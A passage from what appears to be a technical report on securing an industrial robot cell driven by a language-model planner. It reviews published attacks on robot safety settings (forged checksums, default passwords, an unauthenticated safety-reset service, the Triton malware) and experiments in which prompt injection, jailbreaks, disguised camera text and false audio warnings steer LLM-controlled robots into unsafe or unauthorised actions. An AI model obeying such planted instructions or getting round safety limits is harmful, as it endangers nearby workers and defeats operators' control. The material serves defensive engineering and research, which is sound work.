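In October 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, published a third part of the US version of the standard, for companies that use robots. The Robot Report explains that US and Canadian experts wrote it to cover user requirements that the ISO standards leave out. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) summarises it as dealing with safe operation and risk assessment in the cell. Robotics and Automation News (2026) says the part was added because safety risks often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time, and not from the robot itself.

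ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), a related US standard, addresses change more directly. It emphasises management of change for both the robot application and its surroundings, which generally means that a responsible person reviews a change before it takes effect. The standard does not cover an arm bolted to a table, but the principle suits the example cell well, since a new shelf beside the table can matter as much as a new program.

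The workable approach for a planner is to assess once every motion and object the cell permits, and to reassess only when something falls outside that envelope.

| Change | Does the envelope assessment still apply? |
|---|---|
| The planner packs the same housings in a different order | Yes |
| The arm takes a new path within its limits | Yes, if the stopping data cover the worst pose and the integrator has checked the whole space for places where the arm could trap someone |
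| The gripper picks up a longer, heavier or sharper object | Only if the assessment assumed such an object |
| Someone fits a different gripper | Only if the assessment and the safety controller's model include it |
| The new job brings people to the robot more often | Not necessarily, because exposure affects the required performance level |
| Someone puts a shelf beside the table | No, because it could hide a person or create a place where the arm can trap them |

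More frequent exposure can raise the required performance level even if the arm goes nowhere new, so the change is easy to miss. Suppose the integrator assumed that people would reach into the danger zone once an hour. If the planner's requests for help make them reach in every ten minutes, exposure counts as frequent, which can raise the required level from PL d to PL e.

An untrusted planner also can't be left to decide whether a new task is inside the envelope. Ordinary software outside the planner could compare each request with a list of approved objects and hold any request involving other objects until a person has reviewed it. This would catch many unintentional errors, but the software couldn't detect that the planner had labeled a knife as a housing, so the cell still needs physical control over which objects are within the robot's reach.

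ISO describes the user as the entity responsible for using the cell, and adds that a user may take on other roles. A factory that connects a planner to its own robot may therefore end up doing the integrator's job, including the assessment. This work would be easier before commissioning, when nobody has to reopen an accepted assessment and the integrator can still move the table, enlarge the field or choose a slower robot. Bajrami and colleagues also think their method fits best at that stage.

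## Security testing: whether an attacker can change the limits themselves

An assessment of everything the cell permits holds only while the stored limits stay as the integrator approved them. An attacker might not need to enlarge the box around the table to cause an injury. In the earlier calculation with a 1.14 m protective field, raising the monitored speed limit from 0.25 to 1.5 m/s is enough to let the arm hit an outstretched hand before it begins to brake.

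The safety controller stops the robot whatever the planner commands, but it may still be connected to the planner's network. Integrators load the limits from a laptop, operators view them on the control panel, and the ordinary robot controller exchanges status messages with the safety controller. An attacker may be able to use these connections too.

### Routes to the safety settings

| What the route allows | Effect on the limits | Usual protection |
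|---|---|---|
| Sending motion commands | None | The limits themselves |
| Reading the settings | None, but it reveals where the limits are | Often none |
| Selecting a stored zone, tool or scanner field | Replaces one approved limit with another | A safety-rated measurement, if the integrator added one |
| Resetting a stop | Lets the robot move again | A button outside the cell, or confirmation on the control panel |
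| Loading new safety settings | Replaces the limits | Password, user rights, checksum |
| Controlling the operating system of the robot's ordinary computer | Depends on the design, and may include all of the above | Software updates, signed software, a firewall |

Read access to the limits can be useful, because a planner can use them to avoid triggering stops. The integrator can give the planner a copy of the limits, so it does not need a login to the system that stores them.

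Passwords are the most common protection for the safety settings. On Universal Robots' arms, a person unlocks the settings by entering a password on the control panel. The manufacturer's public instructions, *Unlock Safety Settings*, include the default password. If the integrator never changes it, the password still prevents accidental edits, but anyone who can search the web can find it, including a language-model agent.

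According to ABB, anyone may create or view a SafeMove configuration, but only a user with the Safety Services right may load it into the controller or mark it as validated. Locking the configuration requires another right. ABB advises against giving either right to ordinary operators or the default account, and the planner's account should have neither. A planner that uploads task programs may need some write access, so the integrator has to check what that access includes.

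Many cells also contain a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that runs the safety program. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Lock/Unlock dialog box* describes a lock for the company's controllers that blocks changes to the safety program and its inputs and outputs.

A physical key or a confirmation button at the robot protects better against a remote attacker, who can't turn a key over a network. But a planner controls an arm, so the key, the control panel and the reset button have to be out of the arm's reach as well as secure against people.

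### Two tests that changed the safety settings

In 2017, the security company IOActive showed in *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* that an attacker on the same network as a Universal Robots UR3, UR5 or UR10, all widely used collaborative arms, could change its safety settings. The attacker could change the speed and joint limits, remove the safety planes, disable the emergency buttons and sensors, and then move the arm at a chosen speed. The researcher used the manufacturer's simulator, which ran the robot's real control software, and a video shows an arm swinging wildly.

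The researcher could not change any safety settings through the robot's ordinary network commands, but succeeded by taking over the underlying operating system, where a file held the settings. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, was supposed to reveal any change, and integrators often write it on a note attached to the robot. The researcher altered the file without changing the checksum, so it would still have matched the note.

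IOActive had informed the manufacturers in January 2017. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reported that Universal Robots' May update did not fix the flaws, and that a manager said the company was "aware" of the findings. The flaws were still unfixed when IOActive published the details. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported that the wider study, which included these flaws, found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in products from six robot makers.

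The other test involved a mobile robot that carries goods around factories. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes its safety system, in which safety-rated laser scanners detected obstacles and a safety PLC cut power to the motors. Default passwords and a lack of barriers inside the robot's network let an attacker replace the program on the safety PLC. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer acknowledged the problem and later fixed it.

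This second test is the closest to the example cell, which also has a laser scanner connected to a separate safety controller. Separate hardware did not protect the mobile robot, because the attacker could reach that hardware over the network and reprogram it. A high performance level would not have helped either, because the PLC was correctly running the program it had received.

### Tests that took over the rest of the robot

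Other attacks gave researchers control of the robot's ordinary computer without altering its safety-rated functions. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of an ABB IRB140 arm and its IRC5 controller. Working over the network without a valid password, the researchers took over the main computer, which plans the arm's motion.

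They then halved one of the control parameters, and the arm strayed from a straight line by up to nearly 2 mm, enough to ruin some workpieces but far too little to trigger a software limit. They also made the hand-held control panel show that the robot was in manual mode with its motors off when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. Someone who believed the display might have walked up to a robot that could start at any moment. For a third attack, they prepared false calibration data but did not run the robot with them, because the arm might have wrecked itself.

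The controller also had a safety board built mainly from relays and fixed circuits, which users can't reprogram, and none of the attacks altered it. This supports using fixed circuits for simple functions such as an emergency stop. A software limit can't be built that way, because the integrator must be able to change its stored numbers for each cell.

The study covered only standard equipment, so it did not test SafeMove, which is optional. ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities, but told the researchers that its user accounts were meant more to prevent mistakes than to resist attackers. The 2025 SafeMove manual describes a newer generation of controllers, which may not have the old flaws. Still, an integrator who relies on user rights to restrict a planner should ask ABB what kind of attack those rights can now withstand.

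Quarta and colleagues also found signs of 28 industrial robots connected directly to the internet. In their survey of robot experts, 76% of respondents had never had a professional security assessment and 30% had robots accessible from the internet. Only 20 people answered, more than half of them from universities, so the percentages are weak evidence about factories in general.

Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, has published several later studies. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) presented a prototype that locks a UR3 arm and encrypts its data. The researchers raised the security problems with Universal Robots' representatives, who reportedly replied that the robot "is designed to be open". The company also tested an ABB IRC5 Compact controller. *Case study pentesting ABB* disputes ABB's view of the results and maintains that the evidence of vulnerabilities is clear.

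Openness helps integrators, who need to connect tools, cameras and other machines, but the manufacturer then relies on the factory to keep attackers off the network. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by a grant to Alias Robotics, that manufacturers often leave security to users in this way. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in that argument, but official advisories give advice consistent with it.

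The middleware between a planner and the robot can also be a weak point. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) attacked a simulated industrial installation based on the original version of ROS, which was not designed for secure industrial use. All four groups of attacks compromised the network of programs that exchange messages, and three of them took control of most of the connected robot devices, though some devices withstood the attacks. An integrator should therefore assume that an attacker who controls one program in such a network can send commands in the name of the others.

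### Start and reset commands on one service

The protective stop is only useful if an attacker can't cancel it. *CVE-2020-10265* (2020), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the Dashboard Server, a network service on Universal Robots' controllers. The server required no password for commands to start and stop programs, shut down the robot and reset safety.

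Someone connecting a planner to the arm may well want the planner to start programs through this service, but the same connection would also let it send the reset. A firewall that can only allow or block the whole service can't allow program starts while blocking the reset.

Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (May 2026) describes a more serious flaw in the same service. An attacker who could reach the service over the network could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw affects PolyScope 5 software versions before 5.25.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It can be exploited only if the user has switched the service on.

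*ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, does not establish that an attacker could use the new flaw to change the safety settings. It states that nobody had reported any attacks using the flaw. IOActive's attack did reach the safety settings through the operating system, but on software about nine years older.

For robots that can't be updated immediately, Universal Robots recommends switching the service off if it isn't needed, or restricting access to trusted computers. Restricting access blocks untrusted computers but not a compromised planner, because the planner's computer would be among the trusted ones.

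An older CISA advisory, *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* (2018), has the same gap. It warned that an earlier controller ran any robot program it received on several network ports. The manufacturer recommended a firewall, a small private network and no internet connection. A language-model planner often needs to connect both to the robot and to a model running elsewhere, so its computer can end up connecting the two networks that this advice is meant to keep apart.

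### An attack on a working plant

The robot tests were demonstrations by researchers, but in 2017 intruders placed malicious software, later named Triton, on safety controllers at a working petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers shut down a process when, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. Triton let the intruders read and change what the controllers ran.

The plant discovered the intrusion after some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. In 2022, the US Justice Department published charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

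Triton shows that skilled attackers consider safety controllers worth the effort. It isn't good evidence of how likely an attack on a packing robot is, since a petrochemical plant is a far more valuable target. But the key matters in both settings, because an integrator who leaves a controller unlocked after commissioning, perhaps to make the next change easier, removes the one protection that a remote attacker can't bypass with a stolen password.

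### Deceiving the sensors

An attacker could also deceive the sensor without changing the settings. Hiding a real person would be much more dangerous than creating a false obstacle, which would stop the robot and interrupt production but would usually be safe.

Security researchers have used carefully timed light to add false objects to the data from self-driving cars' laser sensors and to remove real ones. Others have used projected light to disturb the distances that depth cameras measure. The best-known experiments used automotive sensors and general-purpose cameras, not safety-rated scanners, so they show that the measuring principle is open to attack but not how a certified scanner would respond.

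A safety-rated scanner monitors itself for internal faults and switches off its outputs if it finds one, but this monitoring may not detect a false light signal from outside. To send such a signal, an attacker would usually need equipment with a clear line of sight to the scanner. A planner that an attacker controls only through text or images doesn't have this equipment, although it can have the robot move reflective objects in front of the scanner. For most cells, changing the settings over a network is probably the more realistic threat, because an attacker can do it remotely and the change remains in place.

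### What a checksum can and cannot detect

The 2025 edition of the robot standard calls for checksums on the safety settings, so it matters what a checksum can detect. Suppose a very simple safety controller calculated its checksum by adding the dimensions of the permitted box. An approved box of 1,200 × 800 × 900 mm would give 2,900. If a transmission error changed 800 to 810, the sum would be 2,910, and the controller would detect the error.

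An attacker could instead choose a box of 1,900 × 500 × 500 mm, which also adds up to 2,900. Real checksums use more complicated formulas, but many protect only against accidental errors, and someone who knows the formula can construct a different file with the same result. IOActive did this with the UR settings. A cryptographic hash, a checksum designed to resist such attempts, makes it practically impossible to find a matching file. A digital signature also shows that someone with a particular person's or company's secret key approved the file.

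Even a strong checksum fails if the attacker can replace the stored value along with the file, or controls the display where people read it. Quarta and colleagues falsified a display on one manufacturer's robot, and IOActive kept the checksum unchanged on another's. These results suggest that comparing the checksum on the control panel with a note on the cabinet protects well against mix-ups but poorly against an intruder.

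A checksum also can't show that the approved limits were right. If the integrator set the workspace zone too large, the file still has a valid checksum.

Only a physical test can reveal that kind of error. For each zone, ABB tells integrators to move the robot across the boundary at two or more points on every side, including the top and bottom, and confirm that the safety function triggers. A box-shaped zone therefore needs at least 12 crossings. The robot should reach the limit at the highest permitted speed so that the test also checks the braking margin.

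The physical test shows how the robot behaved on the day of the test, and the checksum, if an attacker can't forge it, shows that nobody has changed the settings since. In a cell with an untrusted planner, it makes sense to repeat a few of the boundary crossings at regular intervals, because an altered limit would then show up in the arm's behaviour even if the display and the checksum looked normal. The person running the test should command the movement directly, since a compromised planner could stop the arm short of the boundary and make it look as though the limit had worked.

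### New requirements for manufacturers

No industrial robot standard explicitly covered deliberate attacks when Quarta and colleagues published their study. ISO added requirements on cyber threats in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-control maker KEBA, Markus Winter attributes the addition partly to current threats and new legislation.

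ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that the cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. They clearly cover an attack that enlarges the permitted zone, but may not cover one that makes the arm pack cracked housings unless it also endangers someone near the robot.

European law is adding similar duties. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some older texts give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, which specialises in machinery compliance, lists that date among those the EU has corrected. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may remain in circulation, so many existing robots will never have to meet the new requirements.

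Section 1.1.9 of the regulation covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software and data. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from a testing and certification company, says that connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. A computer that runs a planner is such a device, so the rule seems to require a robot manufacturer to consider what happens when a customer connects one, even if the manufacturer does not supply it.

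The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. This partly answers the earlier question of whether an integrator has to prepare for a planner that follows a stranger's hidden instructions, but it is still unclear how much protection is enough.

Technical standards are supposed to answer that, but they are late. In January 2026, CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that companies might interpret the requirements differently, and that the supporting standards were not expected until late 2026. That would leave manufacturers very little time before the regulation applies. One of these standards, prEN 50742, deals with protection against corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, applies in full from 11 December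 2027.

The European Union also changed its rules for AI in machines in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation will now contain the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery and become the primary framework for AI systems that perform a safety function. The planner in the example cell doesn't perform a safety function, because the scanner and the safety controller handle those. Keeping the planner out of the safety functions is therefore simpler legally as well as technically, but the requirement about connected devices still applies.

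### When a compromised planner stays confined

The tests suggest that a compromised planner stays within the approved limits if it has no credentials or interface that would let it alter, select or reset safety settings. Even if the planner can't alter the approved zones, switching between them can let the robot reach almost the whole workspace.

The condition has to include indirect routes. An agent that can't log in to the safety controller may be able to reach an engineer's laptop that can. It may find a password in a shared folder, or use a flaw such as the one in the Dashboard Server to take over the robot's operating system. To check a cell, the integrator can assume that an attacker fully controls the planner's computer, list every device and service reachable from it, and then do the same for each of those devices. If any chain of devices leads to the safety settings, the planner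 is not reliably confined.

In the example cell, a small separate computer between the planner and the robot could accept only a few types of motion command, check that their values are within range, and reject everything else, including resets and file transfers. Unlike a firewall that opens or closes a whole service, it could allow a start command while blocking a safety reset. This computer would need no safety rating as long as the safety controller still enforced the limits, but the planner must not be able to change the computer's software.

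The scanner's stop signals would go to the safety controller over dedicated wires. The integrator would connect the configuration laptop only for maintenance, and a change would take effect only after someone at the robot confirmed it with a key. These measures cost little in a new cell but may require rewiring an existing one. A factory that wants to adjust its robots remotely would also lose some convenience.

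Isolation can still fail because of an unknown flaw or a cable that someone plugs in temporarily and forgets to remove. If the consequences would be severe, the integrator can add protection that no one can change over a network, such as steel end stops on the joints, an emergency stop with its own wiring, or a fence.

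## Attack experiments on language-model planners: what the zones would and would not stop

A planner that can't change the safety settings still chooses every movement, grasp and release that those settings allow. Researchers have found that an attacker can easily take over these choices in many models. None of the researchers describe a safety-rated zone around the robot, so their experiments show what a planner will attempt, but not what a scanner or a software limit would have stopped. To judge the zones, we have to compare each harmful action with what the safety functions measure.

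### Attacks through text, signs and speech

The best-known early result is RoboPAIR (2024), which uses one language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until the model that controls the robot complies. Getting a model to break its own rules in this way is called jailbreaking. RoboPAIR reported 100% success on a self-driving model, a wheeled Jackal robot and a Go2 robot dog. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, criticises the sample size of five runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

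BadRobot, from the same year, used spoken requests to attack robots that handle objects. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) describe its three methods in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. One gives the model a new role, and another rephrases a harmful request so it sounds ordinary. The third exploits a mismatch between the model's words and its commands. A model may refuse in its reply and still output the action, so someone who hears a refusal can't assume the arm will stay still.

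Dorzhiev's own study tested whether an attacker can steer a robot by placing text where its camera will read it. The robot was a simulated TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot, running ROS 2. Its task was to drive to one place, and the attack succeeded if the robot drove to another. Dorzhiev tried three kinds of planted text on five models, with 100 runs for each combination.

| Model | Open request to disregard the task | Text posing as a system message | Text posing as part of the prompt's structure |
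|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average is 84%. Two models resisted the open request, but none reliably resisted the disguised text. Larger models were not necessarily safer, although Dorzhiev tested too few of each size to establish a trend. Small samples were also misleading, because the same attack succeeded in all five runs of an initial test but in only 61% of 100 runs. In 15 of those 100 runs, the model's server answered too late, which counted as a failed attack. Without those runs, the rate is 72%.

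Speech worked about as well as text, with 89 successes in 90 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another attack falsified the distance readings that the planner receives, and in all 90 runs the robot turned or stopped for obstacles that did not exist. This attack requires access to the robot's network, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that access could send motor commands directly. False readings are harder to spot afterwards than direct commands, because the log shows a sensible response to an obstacle.

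In the example cell, the safety scanner has its own wires to the safety controller, so false readings sent to the planner can't hide a person from the controller. The simulated robot had neither such a scanner nor a software limit. A limit would have stopped the robot only if the attacker's destination lay outside it.

### Robots that pass the attack on

An attack on one robot may spread to the robots it works with. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of robots that coordinate by sending each other messages in ordinary language. The teams patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital and escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker talked to only one robot in each team.

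Robots left their assigned areas, used cameras where they should not have, and mishandled the cargo. Of 832 unsafe events, 61.5% followed from messages that other robots had forwarded, and 44% came after at least three relays. GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting direct attacks in the warehouse task, but unsafe actions still spread through its team. This spread scored 0.62 in the study, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is weighted and also depends on which robot passed the attack on, so it is not a success rate.

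The patrol areas existed only as rules in the models' prompts. A model can disregard such a rule, whereas a safety controller can enforce a software limit on the same area without reading any messages. In a factory with several planners, each planner should treat messages from the others as untrusted input, and each robot needs its own software limit.

### A real arm with a knife

In the experiment closest to the example cell, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *ANNIE*) used a real robot arm to test attacks on ACT and Baku, two small learned controllers that turn camera images into arm movements. Neither is a language-model planner, though such a planner could pass its steps to a controller like these. The attack makes small changes to the camera images, guided by a separate trained model that works out, frame by frame, which change in movement would bring the arm closer to causing harm.

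The study bases its definition of harm on ISO/TS 15066 and distinguishes three levels:

- A violation is critical if a gripper with a dangerous tool comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- It is dangerous if the gripper or an object moves faster than a set speed, or if the gripper lets go too early.
- It is risky if the arm touches an object that it should leave alone.

These definitions are simpler than the specification's. The "risky" level mainly concerns damage to equipment. The study also uses a fixed distance, while the distance SSM requires grows with speed, so we can't tell from a critical violation whether SSM would have stopped the arm in time.

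The simulated tests covered nine tasks, with 20 test sequences for each. Averaged over the two controllers, the attack caused a violation in 72% of critical, 52% of dangerous and 50% of risky cases. These averages are calculated from the results for individual tasks and differ from the 52%, 67% and 50% given in the study's introduction. The attacker knew the inner workings of the controllers. When the researchers prepared the attack on a substitute model instead, its success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%.

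For the physical test, the researchers applied the attack to recorded image sequences of a UR3 arm cutting an apple, then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. These trials show that the attack can produce a dangerous movement on real hardware, but they are too few for a precise rate, since the result is compatible with rates from about 12% to 74%.

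Universal Robots' arms support safety planes, but the study mentions neither planes nor a safety scanner. A correctly sized protective field would have kept the arm still while the person stood inside the field. A software limit would have kept the knife inside the permitted box if the integrator had included the blade in the tool model.

The attack is also designed to keep the arm's movements smooth, so that simple checks for sudden acceleration don't detect it. Smoothness makes no difference to SSM, which depends on distance and speed.

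### False warnings that stop the robot

An attacker may only want the robot to stop working. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied short false warnings that an attacker could play through a hidden loudspeaker, which the planner treats as genuine and responds to by halting the robot. They tested four models that accept both images and text, using a simulated controller for a home robot, without a physical robot or a safety-rated zone.

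The models stopped in 45% to 84% of trials with the five most effective phrases and no defence. Different warnings worked better than one repeated warning. On Gemini-3-Flash, a single warning succeeded 74% of the time, the same warning given three times succeeded 80% of the time, and three different warnings succeeded 98.3% of the time. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the model treats different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, as an engineer would treat readings from separate sensors, even though all the warnings came from one attacker.

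Steinberg and Gal also tried six defensive instructions in the models' prompts. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average stop rate from 68% to 12%, but they then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model, Qwen3-VL, seldom stopped but kept interrupting its task to acknowledge the warnings, so the attack still disrupted 98% of its trials. However, Qwen3-VL often interrupted its work without any attack, and Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of that figure to the warnings.

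The choice is easier in a factory cell. The emergency stop and the scanner don't depend on the planner, so the integrator can leave the microphone out. Smoke or leaking gas would still need its own alarm, wired to the safety controller if the robot has to stop for it. If the planner needs a microphone, it helps to send the operator's instructions as text through a separate channel. In the study, this reduced the stop rate across all phrases and prompts to 2.2–3.9%, from 4.9–14.0% when the instructions also arrived as audio.

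### Comparing the harms with the safety functions

The next table rates harms from these experiments and from related work on planners. The ratings apply when nobody has altered the safety settings and the integrator chose them for the fastest movement, heaviest load and longest object the cell permits. They are this report's analysis, not test results.

| Harm | Software limit | Monitored speed | SSM |
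|---|---|---|---|
| The moving arm hits a person | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented |
| The arm leaves its area | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched |
| The arm moves too fast | Untouched | Prevented | Reduced |
| The gripper drops or throws an object | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| The robot handles something hot, sharp or toxic | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced |
| The robot delivers the wrong object | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
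| The robot films people or documents | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| The robot blocks an exit | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
| An attacker keeps the robot stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

The "prevented" rating depends on the usual assumptions about walking speed and working components. If the cell uses power and force limiting (PFL) instead of SSM, the rating for a collision drops to "reduced", because PFL permits contact.

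A working speed limit makes throwing less dangerous by limiting how far an object can travel. If the gripper releases a housing at 1.5 m/s from a height of 1 m, the housing lands no more than about 0.7 m away. The protective field at that speed extends 2.04 m from the arm, so a person outside it is out of range unless the housing bounces, rolls or shatters. Dropping is harder to prevent because a gripper may still be able to open after a protective stop, when a person may have a foot or a hand underneath.

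SSM prevents a moving blade from reaching a person but doesn't stop the person from walking into a stationary one. A software limit can keep a hot workpiece away from a walkway. Neither function contains fumes or a spilled chemical, so keeping such materials out of the robot's reach is more effective.

The zones would not prevent filming, even if the camera is on the arm, because a software limit restricts where the camera can be but not how far it can see. Limits on the arm don't affect a fixed camera above the table, so the integrator would have to restrict that camera's view or its network access.

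An arm bolted to a table can't block an exit outside its workspace zone, except with objects it drops or pushes. A mobile robot's permitted route may pass through an exit. Speed and separation monitoring could then make the problem worse, because a robot in a doorway would stop as people approached and stay there.

The zones also let an attacker halt production without deceiving the planner, because a cardboard box left in the protective field keeps the robot stopped.

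### Missions that are safe but unauthorised

In the wrong-object row, the robot moves safely but does something nobody approved. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking and proposes a second gate, separate from the safety check, that compares each action with a signed mission.

A person first approves a mission, which is a structured description of the task that includes the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. The system signs the mission digitally. When the planner proposes an action, a fixed program converts it into a standard form and compares it with the mission. The robot acts only if both this program and the safety gate accept the action.

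Suppose the worker in the example cell approves a mission to pack blue housings, and someone leaves a note reading "pack red housings" where the camera can see it. The planner may follow the note, but the gate rejects the red housing because the signed mission doesn't include it. Only a new approval from an authorised person can change the mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions that complied with their physical safety rules. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, while the two gates together rejected all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions. The safety gate was bound to accept the unauthorised actions, because the researchers had chosen them to comply with its rules. The test illustrates that a safety gate can accept unauthorised actions, but it doesn't measure how often a planner would propose them.

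They then tested two real planners, with 60 trials for each combination in the table. Some attacks used fixed text, and in others a second model adapted the text to the planner's replies. The figures show how often the planner followed the attacker's change to the mission.

| Planner | Fixed text | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

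The planners deviated from the mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. Claude, the more resistant planner, withstood most of the fixed attacks but swapped the approved object for another in all ten trials that tested this substitution. The zones do not prevent such swaps.

These tests did not use a robot, a simulator or a ROS 2 control loop, so they show that the gate compares written actions correctly but not that the object in the gripper matches its name in the action. If the planner supplies the name, it can label a red housing as blue. The cell would need a separate way to identify objects, such as a barcode reader that the planner can't control. It would also need an inspection step outside the planner to keep cracked housings out of the trays.

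The mission can also be wrong. In an early run, the gate accepted a return to base that should have required a low battery, because the mission didn't include that condition. After the researchers added it, the gate rejected the action.

The study tested too few legitimate requests to estimate well how often the gate would wrongly reject them. The gate accepted all seven, but that result is compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to 35%. If the gate often rejected good requests, staff would be tempted to approve broader missions, which would weaken the protection.

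### Checks that read the plan

Robots don't have to rely on zones alone. A program that checks the plan before the robot moves could flag a plan that involves a knife, a blocked exit or a private office. Several research groups have built such programs.

RoboGuard, by some of the researchers behind RoboPAIR, uses a language model to translate general safety rules into formal logic for the current scene. A fixed program then checks whether the plan satisfies the logic. Even if that program works perfectly, it can enforce the wrong rule when the translation is wrong. When Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a request to leave an oven running with its door open, its model wrote a rule that forbade switching the oven off, so the check accepted the dangerous plan. In their experiments, every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard did so because of a translation error.

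*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which begins with the command instead of the plan. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the user. The system matches these hazards to templates written by people, then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask a person for more information. If it accepts the command, it also creates a contract of conditions that must hold while the robot works. For example, a contract could require the robot to stop if someone comes near while it carries a hot pan.

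RuleGraph, the system Taheri and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to refuse only the harmful part of a request. It splits the request into smaller tasks, removes the harmful ones and makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule. It then merges these plans step by step, and another model call checks each result against the rules.

| Check | Test | Harmful requests that got through |
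|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 70 harmful requests | 4 |
| RoboGuard | The same 70, with an attacker who sees its internal decisions | 7 |
| RoboGuard | 97 longer requests, most of them partly harmless | 9 |
| RoboGuard | SafeGate's 100 unsafe commands | 39 |
| SafeGate | The same 100 commands | 0 |
| RuleGraph | 70 harmful requests, with and without the informed attacker | 0 |
| RuleGraph | 97 longer requests | 0 |

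The new checks still allowed most safe requests. SafeGate accepted 77 of 83 safe commands, compared with 43 for GPT-4o with a safety prompt. RuleGraph handled 81 of the 97 longer requests correctly and completed all 40 requests in a separate harmless set.

RoboGuard's failure rate ranges from 6% to 39% depending on who wrote the test, so the zeros also warrant some caution. Each new system ranked first in a test run by its own developers. Obi and colleagues also tried SafeGate on a real robot, but they give no numbers for those results.

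All three checks need a language model to recognise danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests based partly on hospital injury reports. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, with a best score of 74%. Most were much worse with video than with text.

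In another part, the models were given an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could handle. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but the result supports enforcing the cell's maximum load physically instead of relying on the planner to stay within it.

In another test on the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment when someone could still have prevented the accident. It was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time. A check like this may be useful before a movement starts, but it is too imprecise to replace a scanner once the arm is moving.

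### Why the test results are not failure rates

Jindal and colleagues name ISO 13849-1 among the standards that AI systems still have to meet. A result such as "0 of 97" can't be compared directly with a performance level from that standard, because the result is in errors per request and performance levels are defined by dangerous failures per hour (PFH_D).

Suppose a planner receives ten requests an hour and one in a thousand is hazardous, so that a hazardous request arrives every 100 hours on average. To stay below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the check may miss at most one hazardous request in 10,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hazardous requests without a miss. RuleGraph's 97 requests are compatible with a miss rate of 3%, which in this example would mean 3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, 300 times the limit.

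More tests would help with accidental errors, but an attacker chooses requests deliberately and, unlike a worn relay, can time a failure to do the most harm. Dorzhiev built a filter that checks for suspicious wording and refers some doubtful cases to a second language model. It blocked every attack that matched a pattern already in the filter. When Dorzhiev disguised the attacks in 19 ways, they got through in 10.2% of 570 trials, but one disguise succeeded in all 30 of its trials. An attacker who finds that disguise can keep using it, so the rate that matters is then the 100% measured in those 30 trials.

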